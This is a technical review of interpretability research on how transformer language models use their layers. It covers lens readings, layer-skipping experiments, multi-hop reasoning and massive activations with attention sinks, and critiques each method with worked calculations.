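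Smooth improvement doesn't rule out stages either. Suppose that early layers identify the Eiffel Tower, middle layers retrieve its city, and late layers choose between "Paris" and "the". Each step would make the next token easier for a trained lens to predict, so the lens's accuracy would rise throughout, even though the three groups of layers do different work.

### Guess, then refine

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current version of gradual refinement, called "guess-then-refine". In this account, early layers predict common tokens because they have little contextual information, and later layers replace these with tokens that fit the text. The researchers applied existing tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

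They grouped each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia:

| Tokens, by frequency | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| 10 commonest | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third in the final output. About 80 percent of the layer-1 top tokens that were among these ten differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all of those outside the hundred most common.

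Gupta and colleagues also studied tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D in the MMLU exam or "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a sentence. In the first half of the layers, the permitted answers rose from low in the model's ranking of its vocabulary to the top ranks, and in the second half they mostly competed with one another. The researchers call these steps "option-collection" and "option-reasoning", with a "phase transition" between them, so their account of these tasks isn't purely gradual.

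They checked the transition with activation patching, which doesn't use the lens. They saved the residual stream from a sentiment question at the position where the model predicts the answer, and copied it into the same layer and position while the model processed an exam question. When they patched early layers, Pythia still answered with a letter. When they patched layers beyond the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". The other models behaved similarly.

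This is good evidence that the set of possible answers becomes fixed around the transition. After an early patch, the remaining layers can still attend to the exam question and recover the right kind of answer, but after a late patch they don't. The test doesn't show when the model selects an answer from the set, because it treats "positive" and "negative" the same, and the copied vector may already contain the selection. Patching from one exam question into a second with a different answer would help determine this. If the model selects late, a patch just after the transition should leave the second question's answer intact.

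The patching test also checks the lens. Gupta and colleagues used the lens to predict the transition, which they took to be the first layer where the permitted answers fill the top ranks. The prediction matched the patching result in three models but was too late in Llama 3 8B, where near misses such as "neutral" and lowercase letters took some of the top ranks.

In one further study, of the 32-layer model Pythia-6.9B, determiners such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In another, which looked at three-token factual answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues infer that models use more layers for harder predictions.

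The link between difficulty and depth is looser than the pattern for facts suggests, although that pattern is plausible, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. The three-token figures cover only correct answers, and when the models recalled a wrong fact, answers of several tokens no longer took more layers than answers of one. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to test whether models settle on wrong answers in later layers than correct ones. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but 80 percent were below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 percent of the variance. Belrose and colleagues found that depth was somewhat more strongly related to another measure of difficulty, how late in training the model learned an example, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks.

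### What a trained lens contributes

Apart from the patching test, the evidence for guess-then-refine depends on the tuned lens, and the way researchers train this lens could produce the early "guesses" by itself. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final output $p$ and the lens's output $q$. Suppose that a layer held no information about the text. The lens would then have to give the same $q$ at every position, and the average divergence would be

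$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] - \sum_v \mathbb{E}\big[p(v)\big]\log q(v)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q(v) = \mathbb{E}[p(v)]$. The best possible lens therefore outputs the average of the model's final predictions.

Take three positions with these final outputs:

- "Paris" 0.8, "the" 0.2
- "blue" 0.7, "the" 0.3
- "the" 0.6, "a" 0.4

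The average gives "the" 0.37, "Paris" 0.27, "blue" 0.23 and "a" 0.13. The lens therefore ranks "the" first at all three positions, and the final output ranks a different token first at two of them. An empty layer would reproduce both main findings, that common tokens dominate and that they are later replaced. A real first layer contains at least the current token, so the lens can do somewhat better than this.

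Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they apply it to the model. They argue that the best strategy with little context is to fall back on word frequencies, and that pretraining teaches the model to do this. But pretraining directly rewards only the final output, whereas the lens is trained to make a good guess after layer 1.

They anticipate this objection and offer several replies. They compare each token's average probability under the lens with its average in the final output. The two match, so the lens doesn't overstate the probability of common tokens overall. But a lens that always outputs the average would also pass this test. They also argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer, since every layer's lens has the same training objective. That doesn't follow, because this objective favors common tokens only where a layer holds little information.

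Their best reply is an experiment in which they trained new lenses with the token "the" counting a thousand times less towards the training loss. It was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, which makes it less likely that the lens favours "the" just because training rewarded that token so often. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it changed only one common token, and all tokens share the same correction matrix and bias vector. Whatever the lens learns in order to raise "a" and "of" may raise "the" as well.

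The early-exit checks add less evidence. Gupta and colleagues decoded an intermediate layer with the tuned lens and counted how often its top token matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. But these checks rely on the same lens, and a lens that defaults to "the" will be right whenever the final token is "the" and wrong on every noun. The same problem affects the finding that determiners settle by layer 5. The order in which token types settled stayed the same when the researchers recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks. That measure excludes brief appearances, but it still counts a default token as settling early if no other token replaces it.

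The logit lens shows the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's poor performance in those layers, which is reasonable, but it means that the evidence about early guesses comes from only one method.

A trained lens can also produce an answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, notes that tuned-lens readings sometimes "skip to the answer" in early layers instead of showing intermediate concepts. For instance, if an early vector contains a trace of "Eiffel", a trained lens could learn to map it straight to "Paris", even though the model retrieves the city many layers later. The study instead uses a Jacobian lens, which relies on the model's average response to small changes in a vector.

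Belrose and colleagues had tried to prevent the lens from learning too much by training it on the model's own output rather than the true next token. This removes the incentive to learn things the model never computes, but the lens can still compute something earlier than the model does.

They also ran two causal tests. In the first, they found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens and replaced the stream's values along them with averages. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens therefore relies on features that the model uses, but the model may use them for something other than guessing the next token. For example, a feature that marks the current token as "in" would help both the lens and the model, whatever the model did with it.

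In the second, more relevant test, the researchers replaced the most influential directions in Pythia 160M with values from another text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the final output changed in the same way. The two changes agreed more at later layers than at earlier ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an early change passes through more layers before it reaches the output. But if later layers only made small adjustments to an existing guess, changing the guess should shift the output in much the same direction. This relation is weakest in the early layers, where Gupta and colleagues place the guesses.

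### "Guesses" or "seeding"

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, describe similar readings in different terms. They trained lenses of the same type for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then measured the hit rate, or how often the lens's top token at a layer matches the model's final prediction.

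In the two largest models, the trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final token at about 20 percent of positions from layer 1 (elsewhere the paper gives 28 to 33 percent for that layer). The final token was among the lens's top five predictions about twice as often. The logit lens matched the final token at only about 1 percent of positions in the early layers and 3 to 10 percent through the many middle layers, before reaching 30 to 50 percent near the end.

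Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers "seed" a set of candidates. They interpret the candidates as present from the start, but in overlapping directions that the unembedding can't decode. Later layers raise one candidate above the others, and the last layers convert it into a form the unembedding can read. They divide this process into three phases based on changes in the lens's matrices, although the hit rate rises smoothly through all three.

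The hit rate is one minus the rate at which a model replaces its early top tokens. Gupta and colleagues say that models replace roughly 60 to 80 percent of these tokens, which means that they keep 20 to 40 percent. Lombardo and colleagues find a hit rate of 20 to 33 percent at layer 1. The models and texts differ, but the two findings are much the same. Gupta and colleagues emphasise the majority of tokens that change and call the early ones guesses, while Lombardo and colleagues emphasise the minority that stay and call them seeds.

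Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, nearly every layer-1 top token outside the 100 most common was later overturned. The tokens that lasted must therefore have been almost entirely common ones, such as "the" or a comma. If the same is true of Qwen and OLMo, most of their early hits are tokens that a default guess would also have got right, and an answer like "Paris" does not yet rank first. This may not hold, because those models differ from Pythia and their test data included computer code. Breaking down their hit rate by token frequency would settle the question.

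It would also be useful to compare the lens's predictions with a simple table of the token that most often follows each token. Layer 1 has access to the current token, so a lens could learn to predict "States" after "United" without the model's later computation. Only correct predictions beyond those in the table would suggest that the model had begun to use the wider context. The gap between the two lenses can't show this, because it would also appear if the trained lens supplied the association itself. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that interventions such as patching would strengthen it.

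### What the readings support without intervention

Lens readings do support claims about what information a layer's vector contains. A trained lens can recover the model's final prediction from layer 1 at a substantial minority of positions, and at more positions as depth increases. It can also recover function words at earlier layers than content words. These findings hold whether the model or the lens makes the early prediction, because they concern only what can be calculated from the vector.

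A match in the logit lens supports a stronger claim, because this lens has no trained map and the model would choose the same token if it stopped at that layer. Geva and colleagues used this to stop a 16-layer model early. Their rule gave the same top token as the full model in 94 percent of cases and saved 20 percent of the computation. So for many tokens, the last few layers don't change the model's choice, although they may change its probability.

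Readings alone can't show that early layers guess, that later layers deliberate between options, or that a candidate present at layer 1 is the reason for the final choice. These claims require later layers to use the earlier prediction. To test them, researchers have to change that prediction and see whether the output changes accordingly. The experiment on Pythia 160M comes closest to this, and its results fit refinement better in the later layers than in the early ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found refinement in the later blocks of image classifiers, but not in the early ones.

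## Two halves, one that builds features and one that refines the output

Some researchers hold that the first half of a model gathers information from the text and builds features, and that refinement describes only the second half, which mainly adjusts the prediction at the current position. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached this view in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by asking what the extra layers in deeper models do. Among 132 openly available models, deeper ones performed better even after the researchers controlled for width. The extra layers could allow calculations with more successive steps, or spread the same calculation over more, smaller steps.

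Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it especially sensitive to missing layers. They repeated many of the measurements on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models.

### What each layer adds to the stream

The first measurement compares the length of what a layer adds with the length of the stream it adds to:

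$$r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

Some decline is unavoidable, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, $r_l$ would be about $1/\sqrt{l}$, falling from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. Such a decline would be smooth, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

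The second measurement is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing existing features, a positive value as strengthening them, and a value near zero as writing new ones. The cosine was near zero at the very start, then mostly positive, then negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly turned positive around the middle, at about the same depth as the drop in $r_l$.

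The sign of the cosine is weak evidence about whether a layer writes new features, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the stream has length 1 and a layer writes a new feature of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine is −0.32 if the layer also shortens the existing content by 0.1 and +0.32 if it lengthens that content by 0.1, though the new feature is the same in both cases. The change of sign is therefore good evidence that the two halves treat existing content differently, but it doesn't show that the second half has stopped writing new features.

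In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens also began to approach the final output around the middle. This agreement between measures supports the account, but it is looser in other models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied similar measures to the Qwen 2.5 family. In the 48-layer base model, tested on HellaSwag, the cosine turned positive at layer 27. The lens's KL divergence from the final output fell below half its maximum only at layer 40, and its top five tokens began to overlap appreciably with the final five at layer 45. Part of the gap comes from the chosen thresholds, which mark a point well into the change instead of its start. Even so, the estimated transition point ranges from 58 to 96 percent of this model's depth, depending on the measure.

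### Skipping a layer

To test whether later layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

Here $h$ is the stream in the normal run and $\bar h$ is the stream in the run without layer $s$. A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it added in the normal run, and a value of 1 means the change in its contribution is as large as the original contribution.

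Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers contributed, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Yet the second-half layers were about as important for the output probabilities as the first-half layers. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction separately, without relying much on one another. This is partly because each one changes the stream only slightly, and so barely changes the input to the layers above it.

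The researchers then skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the positions after it. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, they could skip layer 60 up to "Tower" and check whether anything changes at "is" and "in". Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few near the top. So what these layers compute at "Tower" mainly helps predict the next word, and the model hardly uses it for later words. The architecture again accounts for some of the decline, because only attention in higher layers can carry the effect to later positions, and the last layer has none above it. But a layer just past the middle of this model still has more than 30 layers above it, so the architecture would allow an effect there.

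The values are maxima over all positions in ten GSM8K problems. Csordás and colleagues chose maxima to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. This choice makes the low values in the second half more convincing, because no position in the sample showed a large effect, but it makes the high values in the first half less convincing, because each could come from one unusual position. The contrast between the halves may be smaller for a typical token.

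One model, Qwen 3 32B, also departs from the pattern. Its early layers hardly build on what other early layers computed at previous positions. It seems to start combining information across positions only around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of that information. Its late layers still have little effect on later positions, so the second half of the account fits this model better than the first.

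### Shallow and deep models compared

If deeper models perform new kinds of computation, their vectors should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The most accurate maps connected layers at about the same relative depth. Layer 14 of the small model, for example, would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. The researchers conclude that the large model is a stretched version of the small one.

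The result supports using relative depth to compare models, but it covers only one pair. It is also weaker evidence against new computation in the larger model than it seems, because the error measure depends on the whole vector and would hardly change if a new computation affected only a few directions. One could test for such computation by removing the part of the vector that the maps fail to predict. If the larger model then failed on problems that only it could solve before, the removed part would contain something that the smaller model lacks.

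### When attention stops mattering

If the second half does little for later positions, disrupting earlier positions in the upper layers should do little harm to a model's output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, using four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, they froze the vectors at all earlier positions at some layer, so that every layer above received the same vectors. In another, they replaced those vectors with random ones of the same length.

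On questions about capital cities, the models still performed well when the earlier positions were frozen in roughly the top half of the layers, but replacing those positions with random vectors worked only in the top 30 percent. Freezing stops further processing of the earlier positions, while random vectors also erase what they already contain. The difference suggests that a division into two halves leaves out a band of layers, from about 50 to 70 percent of depth, in which the earlier positions need no more processing but the current position still reads from them.

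A third test supports the later of these boundaries. The researchers prompted the model for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The output changed to "Paris" when they did this in the lower two thirds of the model, but remained "Rome" when they did it higher up.

Other tasks fit the two-halves account less well. On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, Mistral 7B matched its normal performance only when the researchers froze no more than its last two layers. The maths model Llemma could still do single-digit arithmetic when they froze layers from 16 of 32 upwards, but when they used random vectors instead, it could do so only if these were confined to the top tenth of the layers. When they skipped attention from a given layer upwards, its accuracy fell to chance wherever they started. So even if the model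 finishes processing the earlier positions halfway through its layers, the current position may need to attend to them until almost the last layer.

This conflicts with an experiment by Csordás and colleagues, who replaced one token's vector at a time with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, replacing a vector in the second half of the model had little effect. The results may differ because an average vector is less disruptive than a random one, or because the model can work without one token's vector but not without all of them.

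In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) looked at individual tokens instead of task accuracy. They gave the 24-layer Pythia 410M the text "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". From a chosen layer onward, they removed the attention output at every position except the last. They compared the resulting predictions at "recognition" and "symbolic" with the intact model's predictions, which had entropies of 2.07 and 4.66 respectively.

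| Attention removed from layer | Entropy change at "recognition" | Entropy change at "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 2.37 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that predictions become less sensitive to attention with depth, and that tokens differ in how this happens. They don't give a layer at which either token settles, and doing so would be difficult because the answer depends on how much change in entropy one tolerates. If one tolerates a change of up to 1, "recognition" settles at layer 10 and "symbolic" at layer 17. With a tolerance of 0.5, both settle at layer 18. Entropy is also a weak test of whether a prediction has settled, because it can stay the same while the predicted tokens change.

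The study proposes that attention selects the general direction of the output and MLPs refine it. On another prompt, removing all MLPs from layer 4 onward lowered the original top token to rank 112, while removing attention lowered it to rank 8. When the removal began at layer 10, the token fell to rank 2 without the MLPs and rank 9 without attention, although removing the MLPs still changed the entropy much more. The proposed division therefore depends on both the measure and the layer, and it comes from one small model.

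### Do harder problems use more layers?

The most disputed claim of Csordás and colleagues concerns reasoning. A transformer that solves a problem in steps can use the result of one step only in a higher layer. One might therefore expect problems with more steps to make use of more layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance, and it rises if the upper layers matter more.

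The score didn't rise with the difficulty of problems in MATH, a set of hard maths questions, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer questions in MQuAKE. Each level had 20 examples. Hu and colleagues also found no increase across three benchmarks, although Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found limited signs of one in a more controlled task. Csordás and colleagues infer that models process everything with a fixed circuit, rather than dividing a problem into subproblems and combining the solutions.

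Other studies have found what look like successive steps within a single pass. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to find the performer, John Lennon (the "bridge entity"), and then his wife, Yoko Ono. The researchers excluded prompts that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since it might have guessed the answers.

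They read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt, which the model continues by describing what the vector represents. They looked for the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared in correctly answered prompts.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Final answer |
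|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The order fits two successive steps. But the averages include only cases in which the method found the entity, and Patchscopes runs the copied vector through further layers, which may do some of the retrieving. Biran and colleagues therefore also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token. Together with their other readings, this showed that information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers.

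In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that the second step depends on the first. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated the model's MLPs with millions of features that are easier to interpret and traced which features influenced which. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

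Because this graph describes an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model only associates Dallas with Austin, though they also found such a shortcut working alongside the two steps. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

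### How both findings can hold

A model can solve a problem in steps without using more layers for problems that need more steps. In Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the model that Csordás and colleagues studied, both the bridge entity and the answer appear on average before layer 31 of 80. Attention and MLP outputs that directly favour the predicted token first appear later, around layers 56 and 68. This fits well with the two-half account, in which the first half finds the answer and the second half turns it into a prediction.

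The steps may also happen at fairly fixed layers. Biran and colleagues took prompts that a model answered wrongly although it knew both facts, copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and ran the layers in between again. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. The test was lenient, because a prompt counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. Still, the result suggests that some failures occur because the first step finishes after the layers that could perform the second. If so, the model would make more errors on harder questions instead of using more layers.

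The depth score could also miss extra computation, because it counts only effects on later positions. In the example about Imagine, the second step happens at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. If a harder question required more layers at that position, the score would include their effects only on later tokens of the answer.

Models may not work through chains of more than two facts step by step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that models answered correctly. For questions with four facts, the final answer appeared in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal for questions with two facts. Readings from such early layers are noisy, and some answers may be popular guesses. But if models often recall the answer to a long question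 directly, the number of facts is a poor measure of how many steps they perform.

The inference that models don't solve subproblems is therefore too strong, at least for the Dallas example. Csordás and colleagues make a narrower claim about circuits. They accept that mechanisms span several layers, but know of no mechanism whose result a model sometimes gives directly as an answer and sometimes passes to another high-level mechanism. Neither the Dallas nor the Imagine experiments show such a mechanism. To show one in the Dallas example, researchers would have to find that the components that identify Texas as an intermediate step also produce "Texas" when the prompt asks only for the state.

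The transformer architecture allows deeper computation for later steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for later steps, especially if they weren't trained to predict the questions. One could test large pretrained models for the same behaviour by replacing an intermediate result, as in the switch from Texas to California, at each layer in turn. If longer chains use more depth, the last layer at which the replacement still changes the answer should get higher as the chain gets longer.

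## Three phases set by a few very large activations

In an early layer of many transformer language models, one token's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others, and it stays that way until near the last layer. This is usually the first token, often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that the tokenizer puts in front of every text. The extra length comes from a few enormous entries in the vector, which researchers call massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) divide a model into three phases based on where these activations appear and disappear. They call this account Mix-Compress-Refine.

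| Phase | Relative depth | Attention | Vector lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Spread over many earlier tokens | Similar for all tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | First token far longer than the rest |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Sharply on a few tokens, such as the current or previous one | Similar again |

On this account, when a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", early heads gather context from all the preceding tokens, although Lad and colleagues found that early attention is mostly local. In the middle layers, most heads attend to the BOS token and add almost nothing, while the MLPs process the gathered context. In the last layers, attention becomes active again and adds details that help choose the next token.

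This account has an advantage over the four-stage and two-half accounts because it proposes a cause for the boundaries. It also doesn't depend on reading predictions from middle layers. But it needs evidence that an event at one token reflects how the model processes all the others.

### How one vector becomes so large

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to their origin in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. One or two early MLPs react very strongly to this direction. For each affected entry $k$, the MLP's output is roughly

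$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Because of the square, an input that points twice as far along $s$ produces four times the output. Most other tokens have almost no component along $s$, so their vectors keep their usual length.

In each of the seven models tested, more than 98 percent of tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in the sequence, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them in later positions, because these tokens attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

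The large values then stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them by adding opposite values. Each attention part works on a normalised copy of the stream. Normalisation shrinks the whole vector to a standard length, so all but the few huge entries end up close to zero. The first token therefore gives the heads nearly the same input in every text, and a head can learn to direct its attention there, which makes the token an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move must still attend to something. Attending to the first token has little effect because the vector that the head takes from it is close to zero.

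The first boundary is unusually sharp. In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the transition at layer 5 regardless of the text, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer. That layer differs between models, and in Llama 3 8B it is the first, which leaves almost no room for a mixing phase before it. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one step. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by starting with long vectors and shrinking all except the first.

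The second boundary is harder to place. In the four Qwen models Sun and colleagues examined, massive activations appeared at 10 to 19 percent of depth, which fits the account, but disappeared only at 94 to 100 percent. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the boundary at 85 percent because the vectors of the other tokens also grow, starting at 40 to 60 percent of depth. The vectors therefore become similar in length gradually, and where refinement starts depends on how similar the lengths have to be.

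### Measuring sinks and compression

To measure sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average the attention that a head gives to the first token over all $T$ positions:

$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A_{i0}$$

The sink rate of a layer is the share of its heads with a score of at least 0.3. If 24 of 32 heads reach that score, the sink rate is 0.75.

Their measure of compression is matrix entropy, which has nothing to do with the entropy of the next-token distribution. It starts with a matrix $X$ whose rows are the vectors of all tokens at one layer. The squared singular values $\sigma_j^2$ of this matrix divide the total squared length of the vectors among perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The entropy describes how evenly the total is divided:

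$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

An entropy near zero means that almost all the squared length lies along one direction. Earlier researchers had found that this entropy falls in the middle layers of language models and then rises again, and they called the dip a compression valley.

The study followed both measures through six models on 7,500 GSM8K problems. When the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy collapsed and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. From layer to layer, changes in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. The study also found the pattern in code and ordinary prose, and in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though it tested these larger models on only one problem. In Pythia models, the pattern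 was present after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

The weaker correlation, which involves the sink rate, is more informative about how the model works, because attention could in principle have stayed the same when the first token's vector grew. That growth was bound to lower the entropy.

### Why the entropy has to fall

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this themselves. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Then

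$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof is short. By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest amount of squared length that the rows have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes all of $M$ and every other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The best direction must capture at least as much. Its share of the total is therefore at least

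$$p = \frac{M}{M+R},$$

even if the other tokens contribute nothing. If $X$ has $r$ nonzero singular values, the entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions. For a dominant first token, this gives

$$H(X) \;\le\; p\log\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}$$

If 100 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1 and the first token has a vector of length 100, then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 100$, so one direction has at least $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 99 percent, of the total squared length. With at most 101 directions, the entropy can't exceed about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 4.6 if all 101 directions had equal shares.

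Those numbers hold whatever the 100 ordinary tokens are like. Suppose their vectors are all at right angles to that of the first token. They might also be at right angles to one another, and so as different as possible, or they might all be identical:

| The 100 ordinary vectors | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to one another | 0.10 nats | 4.6 nats |
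| All identical | 0.06 nats | 0 nats |

The usual measurement gives nearly the same result whether a model keeps its ordinary tokens as distinct as possible or makes them all the same. Testing whether a model compresses the text requires a measurement that leaves out the first row. This would be easy to do, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report it.

Models of protein sequences provide a precedent. In an erratum, *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrected an analysis that had included the very long vectors of boundary tokens. Without them, the measured number of dimensions was higher at every depth, but it still rose and then fell through the layers. The ordinary tokens of language models may therefore also undergo some real compression, but we can't tell how much from the published valleys.

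The dominant direction also can't preserve high-level context, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say that a few dominant directions in the middle layers do this and discard redundancies. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so if it is a BOS token, its vector is the same for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower as for a page of code. The direction that holds 99 percent of the squared length therefore holds no information about the text, and everything the model has computed about the tower must be in the remaining 1 percent.

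### Removing the massive activation

An ablation provides better evidence for the attention half of the account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP's contribution to the first token at the layer where the massive activation arises, and left all other tokens alone. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. The sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1.0, fell to zero at every depth. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

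So in this trained model, the massive activation causes the sinks. Ablations in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M gave similar results, although the researchers had to ablate several layers to remove the effect completely. They mention exceptions in which sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

The entropy after the ablation mostly describes the ordinary tokens, because the first token no longer has a much larger norm than the rest. It could therefore help with the missing measurement, but its meaning depends on the unit. If the value is 0.5 bits, one direction has at least 71 percent of the squared length, since entropy is never less than $-\log_2 p_1$. The ordinary tokens would then be strongly compressed without any massive activation. However, the paper labels the same quantity "normalized entropy" in other plots. If 0.5 means half of the possible maximum, the ordinary tokens are spread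 over many directions. In either case, the ablation damages the model, so its tokens may differ from those of the intact model.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report how well Llama predicts text or answers questions after the ablation. This is a serious gap because, if the phases serve a purpose, removing them should do harm. Evidence from other studies is indirect. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which disturbing the weights behind massive activations made performance collapse. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), leaving out the BOS token eliminated massive activations in three Gemma models and shrank them in the Gemma 3 models, and predictions got worse across the whole family. But the loss of the usual opening token could itself explain the damage.

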